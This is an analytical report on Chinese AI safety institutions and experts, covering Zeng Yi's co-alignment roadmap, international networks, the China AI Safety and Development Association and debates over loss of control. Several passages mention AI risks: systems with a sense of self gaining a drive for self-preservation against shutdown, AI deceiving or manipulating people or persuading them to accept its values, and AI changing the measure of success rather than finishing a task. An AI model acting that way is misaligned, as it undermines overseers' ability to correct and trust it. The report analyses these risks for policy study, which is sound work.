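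The second half is internal, and it is where the brain-inspired background shows. The group wants AI to behave well because it cares, and proposes to build up to that in order:

1. The system acquires a sense of self. It perceives its own body, remembers its experience, knows what it can do and recognises the effects of its actions on others.
2. It learns to tell itself apart from others and to work out what they believe, want and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.
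3. It develops empathy, in the sense that another's distress registers with it somewhat as its own would.
4. From empathy come moral intuitions, then moral reasoning, and finally helpful behaviour that nobody has to command.

Zeng and colleagues model this sequence on the evolution of morality in mammals, which on one account began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and larger groups. They compare the process to raising a child and want developers to start now, while AI is still controllable. They hope that a system that learns empathy while it is weak will keep it as it grows stronger.

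In the final stage, when AI reaches human level or beyond, people change too. The group expects AI to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People would accept some duties towards AI, including respect for its privacy, while AI would accept altruism, safety and limits on its conduct. Both sides would commit to mutual trust and respect for each other's autonomy. Generations of people and machines would revise the list together.

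The paper is a roadmap and reports no new experiments. It cites two earlier studies by members of the group as evidence for the internal half. In those studies, artificial agents with simple forms of empathy put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted. These early results leave open whether the method would work in a large language model, let alone a superintelligence. The paper also offers no test for distinguishing a system that empathises from one that has learned to imitate empathy.

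A harder problem is that the plan uses internal motives and human oversight to make up for each other's weaknesses. The group turns to internal motives because oversight may fail against a superintelligence. But it concedes that theory of mind would also make a system better at deceiving and manipulating people, and it relies on principled constraints, internal empathy and real-time human oversight to prevent this. If the empathy is shallow, the plan falls back on the same oversight that the group says may fail.

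The comparison with mammals is also weak. Social animals benefited from caring for one another because they depended on one another and could die if excluded from the group. A superintelligence might not need people. Giving it a strong sense of self could also create the drive for self-preservation that other safety researchers are trying to avoid. The group's principles for AI include "existence protection", which is hard to reconcile with the ability to switch a system off.

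A failure of co-alignment might also be hard to recognise. If human values are meant to change, a superintelligence that talked people into accepting its own values might look like a success. Zeng and colleagues want AI to remain human-centred, yet see no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values. They don't really resolve this, but they admit that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

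Co-alignment still has some merit. Rules cover only the situations their writers thought of, and a system that understood why a rule existed would presumably cope better with new situations. Combining internal motives with outside checks is also safer than relying on either alone. But as a plan for controlling a superintelligence, co-alignment is much further from being usable than the methods Zeng's group criticises, which researchers can at least test on existing models. It also fits oddly with official Chinese policy documents, which say that AI must always remain under human control, whereas Zeng's group expects people eventually to negotiate with it.

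### The networks that face outward

Zeng's recent organisations have an international focus, and he co-leads both of the main ones with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR-Net) launched in Beijing on 29 October 2025, at the general conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations (ANSO, 2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences initiated ANSO, which connects research bodies mainly in countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Zeng presented AIR-Net as an open platform for AI research with the rest of the world, especially developing countries.

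The network's first product was a joint statement, AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025). It sets out four roles for researchers: pursuing long-term science, guarding ethical limits, helping to make policy, and listening to and informing the public. It also says they should stay neutral and warn of ethical risks in good time. The statement is bland and hard to disagree with, as texts that scholars from many countries can sign usually are. It never mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, though both co-chairs have spent years on those subjects.

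Of AIR-Net's 30 expert members besides the co-chairs, 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. They include Wei Kai of CAICT and researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so the network brings together much of the domestic community. The other eight include one member from IAPS and others from places such as Munich, Moscow, Porto Alegre and Dubai. AIR-Net plans joint scientific reports and regular meetings on frontier topics, which would be a better measure of the network than its launch.

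The second network belongs to the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Two Chinese internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent, a Chinese laboratory and the global mobile industry's trade association founded it in 2022. It set up an AI committee in 2024, with Zeng as a co-chair, and gave the committee a programme on safety and governance. The World Internet Conference lists Alibaba, Tencent, CAICT and China's big telecoms operators among the programme's members, and the AI developer MiniMax as an observer. In June 2025 more than 20 experts met in Beijing to discuss a draft report (China Daily, 2025).

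The World Internet Conference published the final version, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, in December 2025. Much of it concerns unequal access to AI, and it proposes development funds, technology transfer and debt relief for poorer countries that meet agreed targets. It also treats loss of control and threats to human survival as real possibilities, and its proposals on these risks are more specific than anything in the AIR-Net statement.

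| Problem the report identifies | What it proposes | Existing models it cites |
|---|---|---|
| AI might escape human control | An international consensus on preventing this, with rules for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile uses | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Outsiders cannot see what frontier models can do | Monitoring and joint testing open to all countries, with reporting across borders | Nuclear inspections and the duty to report nuclear accidents |
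| A few actors control chips, computing power and data | Coordinated international management of these resources | World Trade Organization, aviation and shipping rules |
| No country can handle an extreme emergency alone | Rapid joint action to suspend dangerous research, halt a deployment or freeze funds | The World Health Organization's emergency committee |

A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate all this, set standards and have some power to oversee how countries carry them out. Treaties could gradually make the duties binding. Experts would handle routine risks among themselves, and national leaders would handle the most serious ones.

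The proposal for an emergency halt to dangerous AI research is striking because Alibaba and Tencent contributed to the report. However, the report does not say who would decide that a halt was necessary, what level of danger would trigger it or what would happen if a government refused. The precedent it cites, the World Health Organization's emergency committee, is not encouraging because the committee only gives advice, which governments can ignore. Zeng conceded at Yenching that the UN is inefficient and short of resources, and that global AI governance may fail. He still considers the UN the only body that fairly represents all countries.

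The proposals on chips and computing power also overlap with China's interests. The report blames export controls for fragmenting the world's response to AI risk, and it presents China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as a reference for others. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the project, and contributors came from Britain, Germany, Brazil, Russia and elsewhere, but the writing group consisted of Zeng's colleagues, people from the Academy's university and World Internet Conference staff. The contributors included no American developers of frontier models, although the monitoring scheme could hardly work without them. The drafting was also careless in places. For example, the report puts American private investment in AI in 2024 at about $10.91 billion, a tenth of the figure in the Stanford index it cites.

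## How the China AI Safety and Development Association was founded

Others besides Zeng Yi wanted a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In June 2024, the month Zeng announced the Chinese AI Safety Network, the Beijing Academy of AI held its annual conference, perhaps the most prestigious AI gathering in China. At a panel of Chinese and Western experts on safety, several Chinese panellists responded to comments by Max Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. Tegmark is an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. Singer and colleagues treat this exchange as the first sign that China might set up such an institute. Eight months later, Tegmark spoke at CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

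### The party's decision and the rival bids

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee published the decision of its Third Plenum, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024). The plenum is a meeting at which the leadership sets out its economic and social plans for the next five years. In the official English text, the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the Chinese phrase as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" and takes this as evidence that AI safety had quickly become a higher priority for the party.

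The promise is half a sentence in item 51 of the document's 60 numbered items. That item is on public security, and it also covers emergency response, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Generative AI appears separately in item 40, on managing the internet, together with online public opinion and the protection of minors. This placement suggests that the drafters saw AI *anquan* as more than content control, but we can't tell from it which harms they had in mind.

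Officials then explained the goal in different ways. The party's explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the People's Daily, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

Many observers thought the party was hinting at a national AI safety institute that would test frontier models. Such an institute would differ from a supervision system, which needs a regulator with power over companies. Elmgren and colleagues later concluded that China had so far created something closer to a platform for talking to foreigners. The party's decision probably made it easier to propose a safety body, but there is little evidence that it led directly to the association.

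Local governments were also setting up AI safety institutions. On 8 July, two weeks before the party released its decision, Shanghai set up an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, as *AI Safety in China #17* reported. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre ran it with the city's information security testing centre, with support from two city bureaus. The new laboratory planned to study safety standards and develop technical tools for governance. By the end of the year, Concordia AI had seen no news of any activity there. The city of Beijing founded Zeng's institute, Beijing-AISI, in September.

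Rumours of a national institute spread over the same months. Chinese organisations had apparently not settled its structure, leadership or membership, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Zeng's slide at the United Nations that September included the phrase "research network", which suggests that some of those involved had already settled on that form. But in late October and early November, policy experts in Beijing were still telling DigiChina that China had not announced a national institute.

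In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were nine countries and the European Union. China was not a member, though a few Chinese experts joined some of the sessions as individuals. DigiChina heard three theories about China's absence: that its bureaucracy had moved too slowly, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. It is still unclear which is right, but under any of them China had a reason to create a body that could ask to join the network.

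### The launch in Paris

The association's website went up before its public launch. When DigiChina examined the site on 6 February 2025, it had many dead links and listed eight member institutions, ten "experts" without stated roles, and no director. The official list of events around the Paris AI Action Summit described the association as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute.

The launch took place on 11 February as an official side event of the summit. Some later accounts date the founding to June 2025, perhaps because Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of the association that month.

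Two of the association's members, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University, organised the event. Tsinghua acted through its Institute for AI International Governance, which published the fullest account of the day, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 60 experts took part, and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, presented the association as a way to carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and said it would represent China in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad.

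Much of the programme was about progress in AI and its uses. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, set out five levels of artificial general intelligence, with consciousness as the highest. Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory, described AI on farms, in factories and in hospitals. In the institute's summary, the most specific warnings about severe risks came from two foreign guests. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as new drugs do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argued that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with frontier AI.

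China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but the institute's list of distinguished guests at the launch consisted of academics, heads of research bodies and the two foreigners. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a writer who attended several side events, describes the Chinese government delegation as low-key throughout.

### The eight founding institutions

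| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The association's address and many of its leading figures; policy institutes with long-standing foreign contacts |
| Peking University | Research on alignment |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi and his work on AI ethics and safety |
| Beijing Academy of AI | A major annual conference; a model-testing platform, FlagEval |
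| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A widely used testing platform, OpenCompass; safety benchmarks that include help with weapons |
| CAICT | Third-party AI tests since 2018; an industry alliance that gathers companies' safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research for the government and support services for industry bodies |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Joint organiser of the launch |

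Four months before the launch, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign institutes. The association includes four of them: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. It does not include the fifth, the standards committee TC260. It also has no regulators or AI companies as members, so it can't make rules for developers or speak for them.

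CCID is an odd member because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI, although it belongs to the industry ministry, as CAICT does. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may give the association the same kind of administrative support it gives industry bodies, or that it may be there to represent "development" among members better known for safety. The second explanation seems a little more likely because CCID's head later spoke at the association's main public event, but it could play both roles.

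Tsinghua is central to the association because of its foreign ties and its staff. The university began with American educational influence and has kept extensive partnerships abroad. It also employs three of the people most closely connected with the association: Andrew Yao; Xue Lan, who leads the Institute for AI International Governance; and Fu Ying, who leads the Center for International Security and Strategy. By mid-2024, Fu's center had organised ten rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Singer and colleagues think these three people could form a secretariat if the association ever set one up. For now, the association's foreign relations can be difficult to distinguish from Tsinghua's own.

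Asked in Paris why China had not created an institute, Fu replied that many government departments, research bodies and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network let all of them take part. Singer and colleagues add that a network let the government avoid choosing a winner. Geopolitechs suggests instead that Chinese research institutions had no agreed leader on safety and that the government had not made up its mind.

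The outcome of the rival bids fits all three explanations. Neither city's new safety body joined the association. But the association's website lists Zeng and Wei Kai, the head and deputy head of the Beijing institute, among its leading figures, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped create the Shanghai body, is a member.

### The six proposals

At the launch, the association presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Singer and colleagues reprint the initiative's six proposals in English and Chinese. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) described the association as "semi-governmental".

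| Proposal | What the association asks for | Does it concern severe risks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive global governance | The UN as the main forum, with AI safety institutes sharing good practice; the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading and running | Yes |
| 2. Preventing misuse | Joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals | Partly |
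| 3. Preventing substantial risks | Scientific agreement on red lines; early warning of AI systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence; more safety research | Yes, most directly |
| 4. Transparent cooperation | Shared information on standards, regulation and research | Only in general terms |
| 5. Technical safeguards | International research networks; expert panels to identify and assess global AI risks | Indirectly |
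| 6. Capacity-building | Help for developing countries with infrastructure, testing platforms and policy | No |

The third proposal differs between the English and Chinese versions. In English, the association wants to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it wants early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds. The difference would matter because somebody has to define a threshold in advance and then measure models against it, while a warning can be based on judgement. It may just be a loose translation, but anyone holding the association to the proposal would need to know which version is authoritative.

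The first proposal is more ambitious than its title suggests. For the world to know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous ones, someone must monitor developers and have the power to intervene. The association did not say who that should be, and it did not commit its own members to anything, such as testing a given model or publishing the results. In the introduction, it noted that other countries' institutes were speeding up evaluation, research and standard-setting, roughly the tasks Britain gave its institute in 2023, but it did not claim those tasks for itself.

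Still, the text is evidence that the association was interested in severe risks from the start. France and India had announced their own counterparts the month before, and neither had mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

### "Association" or "network", "safety" or "development"

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English name replaces "network" with "association", drops "research" and puts safety before development.

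Singer and colleagues consider these choices strategic, with safety first for a foreign audience and development first for readers at home. They also point out that "association" avoids confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. Pairing safety with development is standard in Chinese politics, so a name that mentioned only safety would have been more surprising. DigiChina notes that balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's main themes.

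The word order probably deserves less weight than this reading gives it, because the organisers were inconsistent. The Institute for AI International Governance used both orders in its report on the launch. Fu called the body the "AI Safety and Development Network" in a newspaper article and "The AI Development and Safety Network" in the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. If somebody had carefully designed the English name for foreigners, Fu, as the body's main spokesperson, would presumably have used it. The Chinese word for "network", which is the more accurate description, has stayed the same.

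### Fu Ying's case and her dispute with Yoshua Bengio

Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she argued for it publicly. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an opinion article for the South China Morning Post, Fu (2025) wrote that the network had government support and was equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. She described two levels of concern in China, one about AI already used in finance, healthcare and the running of cities, and the other about future systems. She thought leading Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues about future systems.

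Third, Fu cited the hostility between China and the United States. She recalled that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had asked at a 2019 discussion in Beijing how the Chinese saw AI safety. She answered that people could probably keep AI under control if the two countries worked together with everyone else, but that "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand" if the two countries used advanced AI against each other. She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for spoiling the chance of cooperation.

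Fu thought the best hope for safe AI was to combine America's lead in frontier research with China's lead in applying AI. This is the weakest part of her argument, because she appealed to history without giving an example and the combination might simply produce powerful AI sooner. Her point about rivalry is stronger, because governments that expect an opponent to use AI against them have less reason to slow down for safety.

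On 10 February, the day before the launch, Fu shared a panel with Bengio in Paris. She thanked him for the "very, very long" international safety report he had led, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese translation, and admitted that she had not finished it. The BBC called their exchanges heated. *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), published by Fu's own centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the discussion as lively, and serious but with some humour.

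Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about what both called open source. Most of the models in question are more precisely called open-weight, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Chinese companies mostly favour this approach. Fu argued that it lets more people find and fix safety problems, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, the Chinese model then in the news, than in ChatGPT.

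Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Openness helps with accidental flaws because outside researchers can examine the model. It does much less against deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and later fixes do not reach copies people have already downloaded. Bengio's objection becomes stronger as models become more capable, and it seems decisive for a model that could really help someone build a biological weapon.

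Fu's position is also hard to reconcile with the association's first proposal. The Chinese text calls for means to curb the distribution (分发) of dangerous models, and an open-weight model is the hardest kind to withdraw. The two could be compatible if developers released a model's weights only after tests showed that doing so was safe, but neither Fu's article nor the six proposals set out such a rule.

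### Legal standing, staff and money

The association says it has the government's support, but its legal form and its place in the bureaucracy are unclear. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues suggested the National Development and Reform Commission as a possible sponsor, because the planning agency had recently taken a larger role in AI policy. The following month Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the commission, said publicly that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the first public confirmation by an official.

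Huo's remark fits what Sheehan later heard, that the association comes under the commission. It does not prove this, since Huo spoke of the government in general and did not say the association belonged to any agency. Other sponsors are possible, since two of the association's members belong to the industry ministry. Knowing the sponsor would help in judging the association's prospects. For example, the Cyberspace Administration could make the association's advice binding on companies, while the commission, as a planning agency, is more concerned with growth.

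The association has no known staff or budget, which fits Geopolitechs' early description of it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The Chinese association's members presumably pay for its events and use their own staff to run them.

### Activities since the launch

After Paris, the association did little in public for five months. In July 2025, it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, none of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on safety before. The speakers included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned repeatedly about losing control of AI.

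Concordia AI thought the most notable remarks came from Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio had given such warnings for years, but Yu runs an organisation that tests Chinese models.

The plenary also produced a document, an updated version of the voluntary safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had first published in December 2024. The first five commitments, which cover matters such as safety teams, testing and transparency, stayed the same. The other changes were mixed:

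- The sixth commitment had been to advance research on frontier AI safety. It now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. But the drafters removed the references to AI agents and robots, and did not define the frontier risks they meant.
- A new seventh commitment asks companies to take part in international dialogue and share their methods for managing risk.

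It is unclear how many companies accepted the new text. Concordia AI reported that five firms, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, had joined the original 17. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both accounts may be right if the alliance kept earlier signatories on its list without asking them to sign again.

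The association was still active a year later. MIRI consulted its website in April 2026, and on 18 July the association held a closed-door evening meeting at that year's WAIC. The Institute for AI International Governance's account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), reports more than 70 attendees, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore and science officials from foreign embassies. Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua.

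The evening was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three main dangers from frontier AI. He also presented a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "maturity model", a scale for grading how developed an organisation's or a system's safety capabilities are. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

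The institute's account mentions no joint statement, agreed standard or test results from the meeting. It describes a wider purpose for the association than its founders did in Paris, where they spoke mainly of representing China. The association now says it will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. But the research presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could have done it without the association.

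## The view that Chinese experts' concern is sincere and shapes policy

The association has no known staff or budget, so people who think it matters point to the experts behind it. Singer and colleagues expect it to have an effect mainly by raising the standing of those experts and their institutions. In their account, a small group of scientists and policy scholars sincerely fears a catastrophe and has spent years bringing the subject to the attention of China's leaders.

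In the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia AI founder Brian Tse (2025) rejected the idea that America can neglect safety because China does. He argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition for moving fast, much as a driver needs working brakes. As evidence, he cited a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. He added that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined.

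These measures show that China actively regulates AI, but they are weaker evidence of concern about severe risks because the compulsory checks mostly cover content. The emergency plan is probably the strongest evidence of that concern, since such plans are meant for events that could hurt many people at once.

MIRI argues for this view in a 2026 memo that collects statements by officials and scientists. MIRI concludes that Yao, Xue and Zeng have all voiced concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI".

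### From a foreign meeting to a party document

In the account that Singer and colleagues give, the worry reaches the government in roughly four steps:

1. Chinese scientists meet foreign colleagues who study severe risks. Yao's co-conveners at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).
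2. They put their names to a shared account of the danger. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Xue also signed two of the dialogues' first three statements, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own site, lists Huang Tiejun among the signatories.
3. At home, they restate the danger in terms the party already accepts.
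4. They pass it on through advisory committees, ministry documents and briefings, including the study sessions at which outside experts lecture the party's leaders.

The third step can turn a warning about disaster partly into a claim about who should make the rules. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a "global public good". An article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy helps explain the phrase's appeal. It treats "existential risks" as an American term that makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Calling safety a public good keeps the demand for safety but adds that a few countries should not monopolise AI governance.

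In Shanghai in July 2026, Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, divided AI safety into three levels: systems that dare not do harm, systems that cannot, and systems that do not want to (Long and Wang, 2026, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*). Chinese officials would recognise the pattern from the party's anti-corruption slogan. Xiong used it to make a point familiar to Western researchers, that most safety work still relies on outside penalties, the first level, and that the other two are far off.

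Singer and colleagues think ideas about safety spread best when they complement a country's interests. If so, the party will probably accept proposals for more research, standards and monitoring fairly easily, and resist any that would slow Chinese companies down.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed the most successful formula of this kind, the 45-degree rule. The rule is that safety should rise as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

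*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, points out that Zhou introduced the rule soon after METR, the American evaluation group, published a similar graph. METR's version, which plotted dangerous capabilities against protective measures, is easier to apply because a tester can check whether a model that could help with a cyberattack has particular safeguards. Overall safety and overall capability have no common unit, so the angle of Zhou's line depends on how someone scales the axes.

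The paper that set out the rule also proposed a ladder of safety methods:

- **Approximate alignment** trains a model on examples of good behaviour.
- **Intervention** lets people inspect and correct the system.
- **Reflection** has the system examine its own conduct and keep improving its understanding of human values.

The Logogram essay argues that some methods are on the wrong rungs and that several entries are research goals nobody has yet met. It also criticizes SafeWork-R1, a model from Zhou's laboratory that is supposed to be safe by design, because its training looks much like standard training. But the essay credits Zhou with supporting one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, which is stronger evidence of sincere concern than a slogan.

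In the National Business Daily's *浦江实验室首席科学家周伯文* (2026), Zhou restated the 45-degree rule in July 2026 and linked it to the leadership's formula of "coordinating development and security". When he closed the main forum at WAIC, he said people should never hand over decisions to AI faster than they can verify it, according to Jiemian News's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026). This stricter rule tells developers what to do when safety falls behind, which the 45-degree rule does not.

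But in Fan and Jiang's *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* (2026), an interview from the same conference, Zhou compared AI development to mountain climbing and said climbers must not stand still for the sake of safety. The two statements are consistent only if laboratories may keep building more capable systems while limiting what those systems do unsupervised. Such limits would help prevent accidents in use, but would help less against a system that becomes dangerous while still in the laboratory.

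### How near the danger is

The experts differ on when they expect human-level AI. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015 and has since consistently expected human-level AI around 2045. He was hopeful in that article, though he admitted that people might meet "angels or devils". He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, and said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. The Logogram essay notes that his academy has produced little safety research.

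Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, called the problem immediate before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 he told a conference in Wuzhen that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave in ways their makers can't reliably predict or explain, a much milder problem than a takeover by machines. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons, and worried more about deepfake fraud. He has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He also sees a lasting conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent at all. Zhang is chief scientist at the security company RealAI, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks, but his views go well beyond what would help sales.

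Yao said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was arriving sooner than expected. Jin (2025) reports in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Yao is concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees that traditional algorithms can have. Xue believes that misuse and loss of control have both begun to appear. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human engineers.

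In July 2026 Zhou said that AI's success rate in programming had risen from about 5 percent to 88 percent, while the best models completed only about 3 percent of real scientific research tasks from start to finish. He blamed the low figure on slow feedback, since an experiment can take months. But AI research consists largely of writing and running code, where feedback is quick, so the 3 percent figure offers little reassurance about self-improvement. It may also already be out of date. In September Zhou (2026), in *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考*, told a Shanghai audience that 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and proved the existence and smoothness of solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

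### Whether the quotations are typical

MIRI's memo "Promising Signals" collects encouraging quotations, and MIRI has corrected it with some care. The July version gave the wrong founding date for CnAISDA and introduced a passage from Xi Jinping with the gloss that AI "could escape human control". The October version fixed the date and dropped the gloss. The quotations are still a selection, so a reader can't tell from them how often the speakers talk this way or how many of their colleagues disagree.

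Some experts disagree. Gong Ke, a prominent scientist and educator, argued in October 2026 that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger. In Xu's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview for the magazine Caixin, Gong said that China should not stop to wait for absolute safety and should instead build ethical rules into engineering. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University studies how AI can improve itself safely, and has seen AI systems change the measure of success instead of finishing a task. But Ma told The Paper in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026) that AI is essentially a tool and that talk of doom is exaggerated. At a forum on AI ethics in Beijing in July 2026, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping listed risks such as industrial accidents, failures of public infrastructure, social division and poor public understanding, according to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026).

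Yao is a useful test because outsiders often quote his warnings. His public talks at WAIC in 2026 were mainly about opportunity. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026) reports that on the morning of 18 July he said the real question was how people and AI could form better teams. The next day he spoke about AI's limits. Hu's *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (2026) recounts his point that no AI can solve the halting problem, which is deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. This is true but offers little reassurance, since a system could do enormous harm without solving that problem.

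Between those two talks, on the evening of the 18th, Yao told the association's closed-door meeting that loss of control was one of three main dangers. He evidently holds both views, but his public talks that week focused much more on discovery than on danger, and MIRI's memo alone would give the opposite impression.

### What they say at home

These experts have also warned Chinese audiences, which mostly contradicts a second suspicion, that they save their warnings for foreigners. At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Elmgren and colleagues describe the conference before 2025 as almost exclusively domestic. Zeng Yi repeated his extinction warning in Beijing in July 2026, the news site Guancha reported.

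Xue was blunter at home. At the end of April 2026, he answered questions from Senator Bernie Sanders at a public Washington meeting on existential risk. In the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he discussed "AI risks" in general, without naming loss of control. He described a Chinese approach of acting quickly, fixing gaps later and avoiding heavy punishment where a nudge may work.

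Three months later Xue told the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, that loss of control was the most concerning kind of risk. According to a translation by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, he called runaway self-improvement "a stage that must be avoided". When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue explained the danger but did not say whether it could. According to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he told television viewers in August that technical red lines could work somewhat like the rules against nuclear proliferation.

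Much of the People's Daily interview praises Xi and the party, but that doesn't make Xue's warning insincere. The timing is a stronger reason to doubt it, since Xi had spoken about loss of control earlier that month, which made the subject safe and even useful for Xue to raise. Xue's signature on the 2024 Science article is better evidence of his own opinion, because he signed it two years before the interview.

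The Logogram essay points out that Chinese experts rarely contradict settled policy in public, and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet taken a position, so what they say there is some evidence of what they think. Some may talk about safety mainly to look like farsighted members of a global elite, which is most likely, according to the essay, when their interest is recent and shallow. By that standard, Huang and Zhang look sincere because they spoke early, while Zhou came to the subject later but has assigned researchers to it.

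### Influence or coincidence

Sincere experts may still have little effect. Yao received a public letter of praise from Xi, but it was for his scientific work. Xue's advisory posts let him present his views to the government, but governments also appoint advisers who already agree with them. Even Singer and colleagues call it an open question whether the association can change policy at home.

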